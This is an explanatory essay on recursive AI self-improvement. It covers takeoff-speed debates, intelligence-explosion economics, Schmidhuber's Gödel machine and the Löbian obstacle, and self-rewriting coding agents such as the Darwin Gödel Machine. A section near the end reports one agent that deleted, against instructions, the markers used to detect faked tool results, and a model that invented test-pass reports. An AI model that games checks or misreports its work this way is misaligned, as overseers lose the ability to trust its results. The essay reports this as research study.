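Christiano and Soares disagreed about the importance of *k* in their 2022 discussion on LessWrong. Christiano expected *k* to pass 1 well before any takeoff, with little effect at first. AI would speed up research slightly before speeding it up radically. Progress would be slow but accelerating, so people could forecast a takeoff from its pace while they still did most of the research. On this view, crossing the threshold would resemble the slow doubling in Fermi's pile rather than a bomb.

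Soares replied that the important threshold, for him, was whatever our ancestors crossed and chimpanzees did not, which let humans develop science without redesigning their brains. He considered this lower than the threshold at which a particular mind can sustain its own improvement. He expected sudden jumps partly because a system that can do one science probably has the machinery to do them all. He also guessed that he and Yudkowsky had earlier confused the two thresholds.

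The dispute between Soares and Christiano is largely about whether change will be sudden, not about self-improvement. Soares said self-improvement was not the reason he expected sudden change, and Christiano agreed that AI would eventually improve itself. So far, events since then look more like what Christiano expected. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, an acceleration that took an eleven-week investigation to measure. This does not rule out a sudden jump later, which Soares's argument would allow at almost any time.

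### Estimating the returns to software research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tries to determine which side of the threshold AI software is on. It examines whether progress would accelerate without additional hardware if AI could do all the work of AI research.

Models of this kind build on a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

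A′ = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the efficiency of the software, L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes A′ = constant × A^(1 + λ − β). The exponent *p* is 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Growth can still blow up even if ideas get steadily harder to find, provided the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

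The past gives a way to estimate this. When software improves at a constant percentage rate, the equation implies that

growth rate of A / growth rate of L = λ/β.

Progress should therefore accelerate if software has been improving faster than research effort has been growing. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles roughly every 6 months, based on one estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every 8 months and another that the cost of running one halves about every 3.6 months. Measuring effort by the number of human researchers, it finds that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown. In its model, full automation would then make progress accelerate, and dramatically better AI could follow within months.

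The result assumes that AI can already do every part of the research, that past returns will continue, and that the number of researchers is a fair measure of effort. Forethought also treats improvement as continuous, though it comes in steps. It considers it plausible that researchers could work around both the limited computing power for experiments and the months needed to train each new model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence that software alone could drive an explosion as preliminary.

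Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked instead whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the work. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimated the last number at 6.5. The middle number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index, as Claude Opus 4.8 does compared with Opus 4.7, has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

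To compare AI with this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues used the survey in which Anthropic employees estimated that Claude had quadrupled their output. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering, so each point raised output by about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). They thought even this figure was very likely too high. On these figures the loop does not yet sustain itself, though they expect the gain from each point to be rising.

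The margin is less secure than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using that figure and changing nothing else raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. But research effort has probably also grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. With their original return of 1, Forethought's fully automated research would be exactly on the border between acceleration and slowdown.

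Better data may not settle the question. Ord shows that whether growth eventually blows up depends on returns at every level the AI has yet to reach, so no measurement over a limited range can confirm it or rule it out. Above-threshold returns today would be evidence of current acceleration, but they could fall later, for instance if AI improves some algorithms quickly while others hold back the whole system.

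### Where understanding would enter the equations

None of these models or estimates measures how well an AI understands its own code. Forethought counts researchers and computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues use benchmark scores and reported productivity. An AI could produce the same numbers by working out why its training program is inefficient, by running thousands of experiments without understanding the results, or by writing better training data for its successor. A return above the threshold would therefore not show that understanding drives the growth, and an AI that understands its code well could still have a return below it, since even an excellent engineer can run out of good ideas.

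In Hanson's notation, understanding would affect the functions B and C, which determine how much an AI with given power, optimization and intelligence can improve its code and its mind. Soares suggested one such effect when he remarked that recursive self-improvement is easier to start in a clean mind than in a huge opaque one. If he is right, a more legible design lowers the threshold for self-sustaining improvement. To test this, researchers could give two copies of a model the same computing power and have both try to improve their own design, but give only one an accurate account of how that design works. The difference between their gains would measure how much the understanding helped.

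## Rewriting by proof: the Gödel machine compared with insight

A program could have a complete and accurate account of its own design without understanding it in Yudkowsky's sense. *Gödel Machines* (2003), by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, proposed such a program. It could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formulas of arithmetic can refer to themselves. A later version of the paper appeared in the same 2007 book as Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*.

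### How the machine works

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that take turns on one computer. The solver does the useful work, such as steering a robot, and can be any existing program, however poor. The searcher looks for ways to improve the whole machine, itself included. It works from axioms, statements that it may use without proving them. They cover:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory
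- the machine's initial program, bit by bit
- the environment, meaning how the outside world may respond to the machine's actions, and with what probabilities
- rewards and costs (in one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1)
- the utility function, which turns all of this into one number for the machine to maximize
- ordinary arithmetic and probability theory

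The machine can contain a full description of itself for the same reason that quines are possible. It then runs as follows.

1. The searcher runs a short program that Schmidhuber calls a proof technique. This program writes a candidate rewrite, *switchprog*, and builds a proof about it one line at a time.
2. Each line must be an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines by a fixed rule of logic, or a record of what some part of memory contains. The machine has no instruction for adding any other kind of line.
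3. When the proof technique asks for a check, the machine looks at whether the latest line is a "target theorem". Roughly, this means that running *switchprog* is better than carrying on.
4. If it is, the machine changes a bit called *switchbit* from 0 to 1 and hands control to *switchprog*, which may replace the solver, the searcher or even the axioms.

A Gödel machine's proofs can include records of the machine's own memory, which is unusual. Schmidhuber allowed them because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output. But reading memory changes some of it, so the machine timestamps each record and does not read anything that the reading would alter.

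### The target theorem

In full, the target theorem is

*u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 1), *Env*(*t*₁)] > *u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 0), *Env*(*t*₁)].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *t*₁ | A time slightly in the future, so that the machine can finish checking the proof before it has to switch |
| *s*(*t*₁) | Everything in the machine's memory at that time, including its program and *switchprog* |
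| *Env*(*t*₁) | The state of the environment at that time |
| *switchbit* | The bit that decides whether *switchprog* runs |
| ⊕ | "With this change": *s* ⊕ (*switchbit* = 1) is the state *s* with *switchbit* set to 1 |
| *u* | The utility function |

Utility will usually be the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)].

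Here *t* is the current step, *T* is the last step of the machine's life, and *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t*. E is the average over all the ways the environment might respond, weighted by probability. The left side of the target theorem is therefore the expected reward if *switchprog* runs at *t*₁, and the right side is the expected reward if it does not.

The theorem compares making a rewrite now with leaving *switchbit* at 0. Schmidhuber argues that this keeps the machine from taking the first small gain and missing a bigger one. If *switchbit* stays at 0, the searcher keeps running and may find a better rewrite, so the value of waiting already includes the value of every rewrite it would find later. A rewrite that satisfies the theorem is therefore better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality.

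The Gödel machine's chosen rewrite is the best only relative to its axioms, its utility function and what its searcher would later find. If a far better design exists but the searcher would never reach it, the rewrite is not compared with that design. The argument also depends on the axioms being consistent, meaning that they do not lead to a contradiction.

### A faster subroutine

Schmidhuber's example of an easy proof is one that justifies a rewrite doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The machine only has to show which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. The arithmetic is simpler if the subroutine belongs to the solver instead.

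Suppose the solver earns one point per task, and a task takes 100 steps, of which 40 go to looking up a name. A candidate rewrite would install a faster search that needs only 20, so that a task takes 80 steps. Installing it would use up 5,000 of the solver's steps. If the solver has R steps left to live, then

points without the rewrite = R/100

points with the rewrite = (R − 5,000)/80.

The rewrite lets the solver complete more tasks if more than 25,000 steps remain. With a million steps left, the solver would complete 12,437 tasks after the rewrite, instead of 10,000 without it. With only 20,000 left, it would complete 187 instead of 200, so the machine should keep the slow search.

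This assumes the machine will never change again. Suppose instead that, 100,000 steps from now, the searcher would find a second rewrite that cuts a task to 50 steps and also takes 5,000 steps to install.

| Choice with a million steps left | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Never rewrite | 10,000 |
| Install the 80-step version and delete the searcher | 12,437 |
| Wait for the 50-step version | 18,900 |
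| Install the 80-step version, keep searching, then install the 50-step version | 19,087 |

A greedy machine would compare the second row with the first and delete its searcher. A Gödel machine with true axioms could not prove the target theorem for that rewrite, because waiting is worth more. It should choose the last row, but to justify that choice it has to prove something about the rewrites it will make later, which is very hard.

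The example also holds only if the solver's work is worth something. In October 2004, on SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity, Yudkowsky imagined a Gödel machine whose first solver keeps pressing a button that delivers the equivalent of a nasty electric shock. Doubling the solver's speed would double the number of shocks. A proof that the new program does exactly what the old one did, only faster, is therefore a proof of improvement only if the axioms also imply that the old program was doing some good.

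### What the machine passes over

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must therefore ignore some useful rewrites. A real machine will ignore many more because it will run out of time or memory before it finds the proof. He adds that humans cannot do much either where no proof exists.

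That last point is doubtful, since people often adopt improvements without proof. Neural network developers choose a training method because it did well in experiments, and they rarely have a proof that it will work in the next run. In the SL4 discussion, Michael Roy Ames observed that people accept a reasonable amount of doubt and move on, and that the amount of proof they want varies.

The Gödel machine can handle some uncertainty, because its proofs can be about probabilities. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8:00 p.m., and the shops close at 8:30. It can prove that leaving now is better than staying at home, without working out the best route. Yudkowsky suspected that most useful cases would be harder than this. Alpha-beta search, a shortcut used in chess programs, skips moves that cannot affect the result, and it provably always picks a move as good as a full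 search would. Yudkowsky had never seen a formal system for proving that a shortcut that works only some of the time is worth having on average, and he thought this might be a new class of problem.

The axioms about the environment are another weak point. They are easy to write for a machine that sorts lists. But Schmidhuber also describes a robot that must find hidden gasoline depots before it runs out of fuel, and there he assumes that environments which are hard to compute are unlikely. If this assumption is false, the robot's proofs will still be valid, but they won't describe the robot's actual environment. The programmer Wei Dai pointed out to Yudkowsky that the axioms might have bugs the AI couldn't fix, such as a carelessly defined utility function. Yudkowsky agreed and called this the whole problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell, but he thought it hardly fair to blame Schmidhuber unless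 he was planning to build the machine.

Proof search is also extremely slow. Schmidhuber's searcher works in phases, and in phase *i* it gives each proof technique *w* a budget of

2^*i* × P(*w*) steps, where P(*w*) = K^(−length of *w*)

and K is the number of instructions in the programming language. Short techniques thus get more time than long ones. Suppose K is 10, and the technique that would find the first useful rewrite is 20 instructions long and needs 1,000 steps. P(*w*) is then 10^(−20), so *w* finishes only in a phase with a total budget of at least 10^23 steps. At a billion steps per second, using that budget would take more than three million years.

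Schmidhuber calls the search optimal because the factor 1/P(*w*) stays the same however large the problem gets. The machine could also speed up its own search, but it would need the slow search to find the first speedup. He ends the paper by asking which useful theorems programmers should supply in advance, so that the searcher does not have to prove them. The machine therefore needs a good deal of human insight to start. Michael Zhang, a doctoral student at Toronto, wrote that assuming such a searcher "almost feels like cheating". He reasoned that if a Gödel machine would give us general AI, then building one must be as hard as building general AI.

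### What Steunebrink and Schmidhuber built

Schmidhuber was more hopeful. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), he gave a high probability that sometime in the next few decades an AI would improve itself to a massively superhuman level within hours or days. His main reason was that some of his group's work seemed "almost there", and he listed the Gödel machine first.

In the same year, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, reported that they knew of no full implementation and were still working on one. They had found the original design awkward to program. Its utility function adds up rewards over future time steps, but a programmer needs to know which instructions will run in those steps. They solved this with continuations, a standard tool in languages such as LISP. A continuation is a description of what a program is going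 to do next. The target theorem then becomes

*u*(*s*, {wait until *t*; run *switchprog*}) > *u*(*s*, {carry on as scheduled}).

The new version names *switchprog*, whereas the old one referred only to a single bit. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also made explicit that the machine must score both sides of the comparison with its present utility function. Otherwise it could give itself a utility function that scores every outcome highly and count that as progress.

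The machine can look for a proof in two ways. It can pick a candidate and run both continuations on a copy of itself until one is provably better, or it can derive theorems from the axioms until it reaches one with the right form. It can also mix the two methods, which is why the title refers to a family.

Schmidhuber's group got one part of the Gödel machine working, a program's access to its own code and state. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink, a researcher in the group, describes Sleight, a system that lets a running program inspect and change its own code, variables and list of pending operations. Sleight divides the work into tiny blocks, and the program can stop to inspect itself between any two of them, about 50 million times a second on an ordinary desktop computer. A process can easily cripple itself, but it can't crash the underlying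 system. The group's chapter in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) is also mostly about self-reflective systems.

This is close to the open access that Yudkowsky wanted for a seed AI, but by itself it improved nothing. In 2013 Steunebrink was still trying to describe exactly, inside the system, how the system runs. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, since they normally assume that what they reason about does not change. Here they would have to reason about a running program that contains the prover.

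Steunebrink wasn't optimistic that anyone could program an "ultimate algorithm" and then just wait. He expected to spend a lot of time interacting with AI systems, testing and correcting them as parents and schools do with children, and he was also working on that approach. This resembles the teaching in Yudkowsky's later stages. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which does run, kept the name but dropped the proof requirement.

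### The Löbian obstacle

Steunebrink also mentioned a possible theoretical hurdle, Löb's theorem. The difficulty it causes already appears with two generations of a machine.

Imagine a program that runs a steam boiler and may open a valve only if it can prove that the boiler will not burst. Call this program the parent. It is considering whether to replace itself with a child that has the same axioms and the same rule but thinks twice as fast. Anyone would call this a safe improvement. The parent, however, has to prove that it is safe, and the natural argument goes like this:

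1. If the child opens a valve, it has a proof that opening the valve is safe.
2. Whatever the child can prove is true.
3. So opening the valve is safe.

The parent can establish the first step by reading the child's code. The second step is the problem, because the child uses the parent's own axioms. Call this system of axioms and rules T, and write □S for "T proves S". For each statement S of the form "opening this valve now is safe", the parent needs T to prove

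□S → S,

meaning that if T proves S, then S is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove this only when it can already prove S.

A short proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □S → S, and we add "S is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove S, and therefore that adding "S is false" to T causes no contradiction. It has then proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Adding "S is false" to T can cause an inconsistency only if T already proves S, so T proves S.

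The parent would therefore have to prove beforehand that every valve is safe to open at any time, and if that were so, the child would not need a rule. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, get an equally absurd result in their model, where the parent would have to prove that the child's default action is the worst one possible. The parent could still check any particular proof the child showed it, but to replace itself it would have to approve all of the child's future proofs in advance, which it can't do.

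Yudkowsky raised the problem in the 2004 discussion, where he wrote that a Gödel machine could switch to a new proof checker only by proving that whatever the checker accepts is true. He and Marcello Herreshoff treated it at length in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which the machine itself can't prove.

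Fallenstein and Soares found a further difficulty on the right side of the target theorem, which covers the case where the machine carries on unchanged. In that case, the machine keeps a proof checker that it can't prove consistent. An inconsistent checker might accept a proof of anything, including, by luck, a proof that leads the machine to adopt the best possible policy. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that a given rewrite is strictly better than carrying on unchanged.

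Some rewrites escape both difficulties. Schmidhuber describes a world in which the machine can earn the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, while its solver is in a long setup phase that earns nothing. Pressing the lever now is better than pressing it later, whether or not the axioms are consistent, and the rewrite requires no trust in future proofs. But this rewrite doesn't produce a better self-improver. Seed AI depends on rewrites that do, and those require trust in later proofs.

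### Ways around the obstacle

The obvious remedy, an extra axiom saying that whatever T proves is true, makes T inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with what they call the procrastination paradox, in which an AI's only goal is to press a certain button, no matter when. The AI reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press it later. Either way it will press the button, so it can wait. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

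A safer remedy uses a sequence of axiom systems. T₀ is the standard set of axioms for mathematics. T₁ adds the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₇ can approve a child that uses T₆, which can approve a grandchild that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the line reaches T₀ and has to stop. Each generation also has weaker axioms than the one before, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the system.

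Benja Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of systems in which each can trust the next, so the rewrites never have to stop. The trust covers only statements that some condition a computer can check holds at every moment. The condition "the boiler has not burst by time *n*" qualifies if the environment is computable, so the parent could approve an endless line of children. With some extra work, the method also covers a utility function that gives less and less weight to later rewards. Fallenstein and Soares considered this promising, but wrote in 2014 that a fully satisfying solution was still an open problem.

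Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues tried replacing proofs with probabilities, but the procrastination paradox came back in almost the same form. This suggests the difficulty comes from how much an AI trusts its successors, not only from formal logic.

Goertzel and Wei Dai had suggested a more practical solution in 2004. They argued that a new proof checker doesn't have to be *right*, as long as it accepts the same theorems as the old one. In reply, Yudkowsky sketched a machine that would test new checkers differently from other rewrites. A new checker would only have to reject everything the old one would have rejected, while any other rewrite would have to raise expected utility. Schmidhuber's design doesn't make this distinction. It always replaces the whole source code at once, as a commenter points out in the LessWrong discussion *AI reflection problem*.

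Yudkowsky warned that he had not formalized his sketch and that it might contain a catastrophic flaw. The machine would also need some permanently fixed parts, such as the checker's connection to everything else, so it could not rewrite all of itself. He would not have been satisfied with it for a true seed AI, because he wanted one that could consider whether classical mathematics is better than intuitionistic mathematics, a stricter kind that rejects some proofs by contradiction. If each new checker may accept only what the old one accepted, the machine can get faster, but it can't loosen standards it finds too strict.

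### Proof and insight compared

A Gödel machine needs an exact description of its program, its hardware and everything in the world that affects its reward, but it doesn't need to know what any part is for. A young seed AI could start with one small component and a rough idea of its purpose. In a sense, though, a target theorem does what Yudkowsky wanted from holonic understanding, because its proof connects a change in the code to the purpose of the whole system. But the Gödel machine finds this connection by trying out programs, shortest first. It can reuse proof techniques that have worked before, but it starts with no notion of why they worked.

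The Gödel machine changes its code only when it can prove the change is an improvement, whereas Yudkowsky's AI could act on a good explanation of why a new design should work better, and then test it. This weaker requirement lets more mistakes through. When Eurisko replaced EQUAL with EQ throughout its own code, requiring proof would have prevented most of the damage, because the two functions are not always interchangeable.

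A proof does not protect against a badly chosen goal. If Lenat had built a Gödel machine with Eurisko's worth scores as its utility function, it could have found a valid proof that a heuristic should claim credit for other heuristics' discoveries. An AI that knew what the scores were for could have recognized this as cheating, but it would also have had to care about that purpose to avoid doing it.

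Each approach misses gains that the other could find. The shortcut in *Quake III Arena* that relies on a strange constant, for example, suits proof. Its inputs have 32 bits, so a computer can try all of the roughly four billion and record the largest error. That amounts to a proof that the shortcut is accurate enough, without anyone knowing why the constant works. Insight did better when Lenat broke Eurisko's long blocks of code into small slots. This made useful heuristics much easier to find, but only after years of work, and it is hard to see what axioms could have proved in advance that the change would help.

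Fallenstein and Soares describe a design that combines insight with proof. An intelligent but untrusted "suggester" proposes an action along with a proof that it is at least as good as some safe default, such as doing nothing, and a simple verifier checks the proof. The suggester can use any amount of insight without making the verifier less reliable.

This arrangement also supplies what Schmidhuber's searcher lacks and would need to be practical, a way to recognize promising rewrites and proofs. Yudkowsky complained in 2004 that he had not seen how a Gödel machine would decide which proofs to try. The 2006 version of Schmidhuber's paper describes a budget based on program length for this, but searching that way could take three million years. If the ability to recognize promising candidates came from understanding the code, understanding would still drive the improvement, and proof would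 filter out mistakes.

### Cheaper proofs in 2026

In his paper, Schmidhuber addressed the objection that AI could not prove hard theorems without human help. He replied that important proofs already relied on automated search, and that humans face the same fundamental limits. The objection is much weaker now. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems with proofs that a computer could check. By 2026, AI systems were also writing computer-checked proofs of research-level mathematics.

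An AI of this kind does not need to try proof techniques in order of length. It can probably produce many of the proofs about ordinary source code that a Gödel machine would need, such as a proof that a faster search always returns the same name as the slower one. This removes much of the practical objection to requiring proof for such changes. Greater skill at finding proofs does not remove the Löbian obstacle, which is a theorem about what a system can prove at all.

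The axioms about the world are no easier to write. AlphaProof could rely on standard axioms that mathematicians had agreed on long ago, and people translated each Olympiad problem into an exact formal statement before it started. Fallenstein and Soares considered formal logic a natural tool for reasoning about a future version's source code but a poor one for reasoning about the physical environment. Much of what matters for a neural network is also hard to reason about in formal logic. An AI could now prove that a new program feeds its successor the same training examples as the old program in half the time. To learn whether different examples would make the successor more capable, it would still have to train one on them and test it.

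## Improvement by trial and selection, without full understanding

Testing can also replace proof and insight altogether. A system can make altered copies of itself, measure how well each performs, and keep the best, even if nobody knows why they are better. Evolution works roughly this way, and it produced human intelligence.

### Evolution as design without intelligence

In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky described evolution as design-and-test with intelligence set to zero. Mutations are small, random changes at the lowest level of the genome. Natural selection then tests whole organisms, and only against conditions that have already occurred.

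Evolution is bad at finding changes that help only in combination. The fast name search, for example, needs an alphabetical list. Sorting the list wastes time if the program still checks every entry, and using the fast search on an unsorted list makes the program miss people. A programmer would make both changes together. If random editing produced each change in one copy out of a million, only one copy in a trillion would have both, and selection would tend to remove the copies that had just one.

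Yudkowsky wrote that "evolution never refactors its code", meaning that it never reorganizes a design the way programmers reorganize a program. His example is the genetic code, which has 64 three-letter "words" but uses them for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Reassigning a spare word to a new amino acid would be disastrous without millions of simultaneous changes, because genes throughout the organism already contain that word.

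Evolution built brains through long series of changes, most of which helped on their own. Some genes came to control large features of the body, so a small mutation could have an organized effect. Yudkowsky therefore accepted that self-improvement might not require general cognition. On this view, comprehension speeds up improvement but is not strictly necessary, and its importance depends on how fast improvement can be without it.

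### Gradient descent

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which is much faster than random mutation. It starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

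new weight = old weight − step size × slope.

Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. For an input of 2, the right answer is 6. If the loss is the squared error, (2*w* − 6)², its slope is 4(2*w* − 6). With a step size of 0.1, training goes like this:

| Step | *w* | Output | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
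| 2 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.026 | −0.64 |

The weight approaches 3, although nothing in the procedure represents the idea of tripling a number. The same rule works on a language model. If the model has eight billion weights, measuring the slopes by changing one weight at a time would take eight billion runs per step. Backpropagation, the standard method, finds all the slopes together with about as much computation as three runs. Gradient descent can therefore make coordinated changes to billions of weights, though it follows the local slope and cannot plan ahead.

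Training can improve a network without anyone understanding the result, but developers do need to understand how to choose the training data, the loss and the architecture. Weston and Foerster classify self-improvement by which of these the system can change in addition to its weights. In classic training it changes only its weights. In full recursive self-improvement, which they call a theoretical vision, it could change everything.

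Gradient descent is strong evidence that a mind can improve a great deal without anyone, including the mind itself, understanding it. But gradient descent itself does not improve during training.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

A language model that works as a programmer needs a scaffold, an ordinary program that holds the model's instructions, runs its tools and controls its workflow. Because a scaffold is readable source code, it resembles what Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to edit much more than a network's weights do.

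An early system of this kind was the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023. It began with an "improver", a short program that prompted a language model for better versions of another program and returned the one that scored best. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code and scored each new improver by how well it improved other programs. The language model stayed the same. The improver got better over several rounds with GPT-4 but got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

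Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, objected that skill at the tasks in such systems does not always bring skill at self-modification. They chose programming as their system's task, because rewriting a scaffold is also programming. Their first agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

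1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt another 140.
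5. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

An agent can change its prompts, tools and workflow. It cannot change the language model, the benchmark, the archive or the rule for picking parents. That rule gives each agent a weight:

weight = 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so it is almost three times as likely to be picked. The search thus favors good agents without focusing only on the current best.

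After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The gain on the full set is probably the better estimate, because the search favored agents that happened to do well on those 50 tasks.

Some of the changes let the agents view selected lines of a file, replace a short piece of text without rewriting the whole file, and make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

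Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each working child replaces its parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a search that always used the top scorer would have abandoned them. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the runs without an archive or with a fixed modifier cost about $10,000 each, so the comparison is not quite even. However, Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed modifier's gains tapered off early, so a larger budget might not have helped that run much.

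The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote out a made-up command and a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. The scaffold put special markers on real tool use, so the evaluation code could detect faked results by checking for those markers in the model's own text.

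One agent got a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had been told to leave alone the markers that the evaluation code used to detect invented results, but it removed them, so the model could go on inventing results undetected. Another agent scored 1.67 by actually reducing the problem. Selection on the score alone would favor the agent that cheated, much as Eurisko's scoring had rewarded a heuristic for claiming undeserved credit.

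Zhang and colleagues had hidden the evaluation code from the agents in this experiment, and they found that cheating was more common when the agents could see it. They also checked the main runs by hand, because o1 could see the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements, and found no agent that had stored answers to particular tests.

### Later systems

Maxime Robeyns and colleagues developed a similar system, SICA, at about the same time. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the agent with the best benchmark results directs the next change. One of its sub-agents studies the archive and proposes an improvement, another writes the code, and a separate step verifies it. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always used the best agent as the parent imitated this approach.

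*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) credits the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) with recognizing that an agent's high score does not guarantee good descendants. That system rates an agent by the results of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks but its descendants average 30%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants average 45%. SICA would build on A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on B. Its designers proved that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates the worth of future rewrites from descendants that have already run, whereas the original Gödel machine must prove it.

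Other systems differ in when they rewrite themselves or how much of the process they can rewrite. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, changes its scaffold while working on a task, mainly by altering its tools. Hyperagents, from 2026, can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this has brought gains in more than one field. Zhang and colleagues had kept their search process fixed to save computation, and warned that evolving it as well might take exponentially more.

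Benchmark scores are a poor way to compare such systems across years, because the language models inside them also improve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models can do well on current coding benchmarks with simpler scaffolds.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind used a similar search to speed up the training of its own models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaEvolve, a system in which people supply a working program, mark the parts that may change and write a function that scores the results. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database and shows it to a Gemini model along with other successful attempts. The model suggests edits, the scoring function tests the new program, and the result goes into the database.

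One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel (a low-level routine) that multiplies large grids of numbers during Gemini's training. The kernel splits each grid into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the grid and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote rules for choosing the size and timed them on Google's chips. Novikov and colleagues used half of the grid shapes for the search and kept the other half to check that the rules also worked on shapes outside it. A bad rule could slow the kernel but not make its answers wrong.

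With the best rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. Finding the rule took days, compared with several months for human engineers.

These two percentages also imply a limit on how much training time a faster routine could save. A routine that is 23% faster takes about 81% of its former time. If that 19% saving cut total training time by 1%, the routine had taken up only about 5% of the total, so even an instant version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helped train its own successors. But a model that finishes training in 99 days instead of 100 is no better at suggesting the next improvement, unless Google uses the extra day to train it further.

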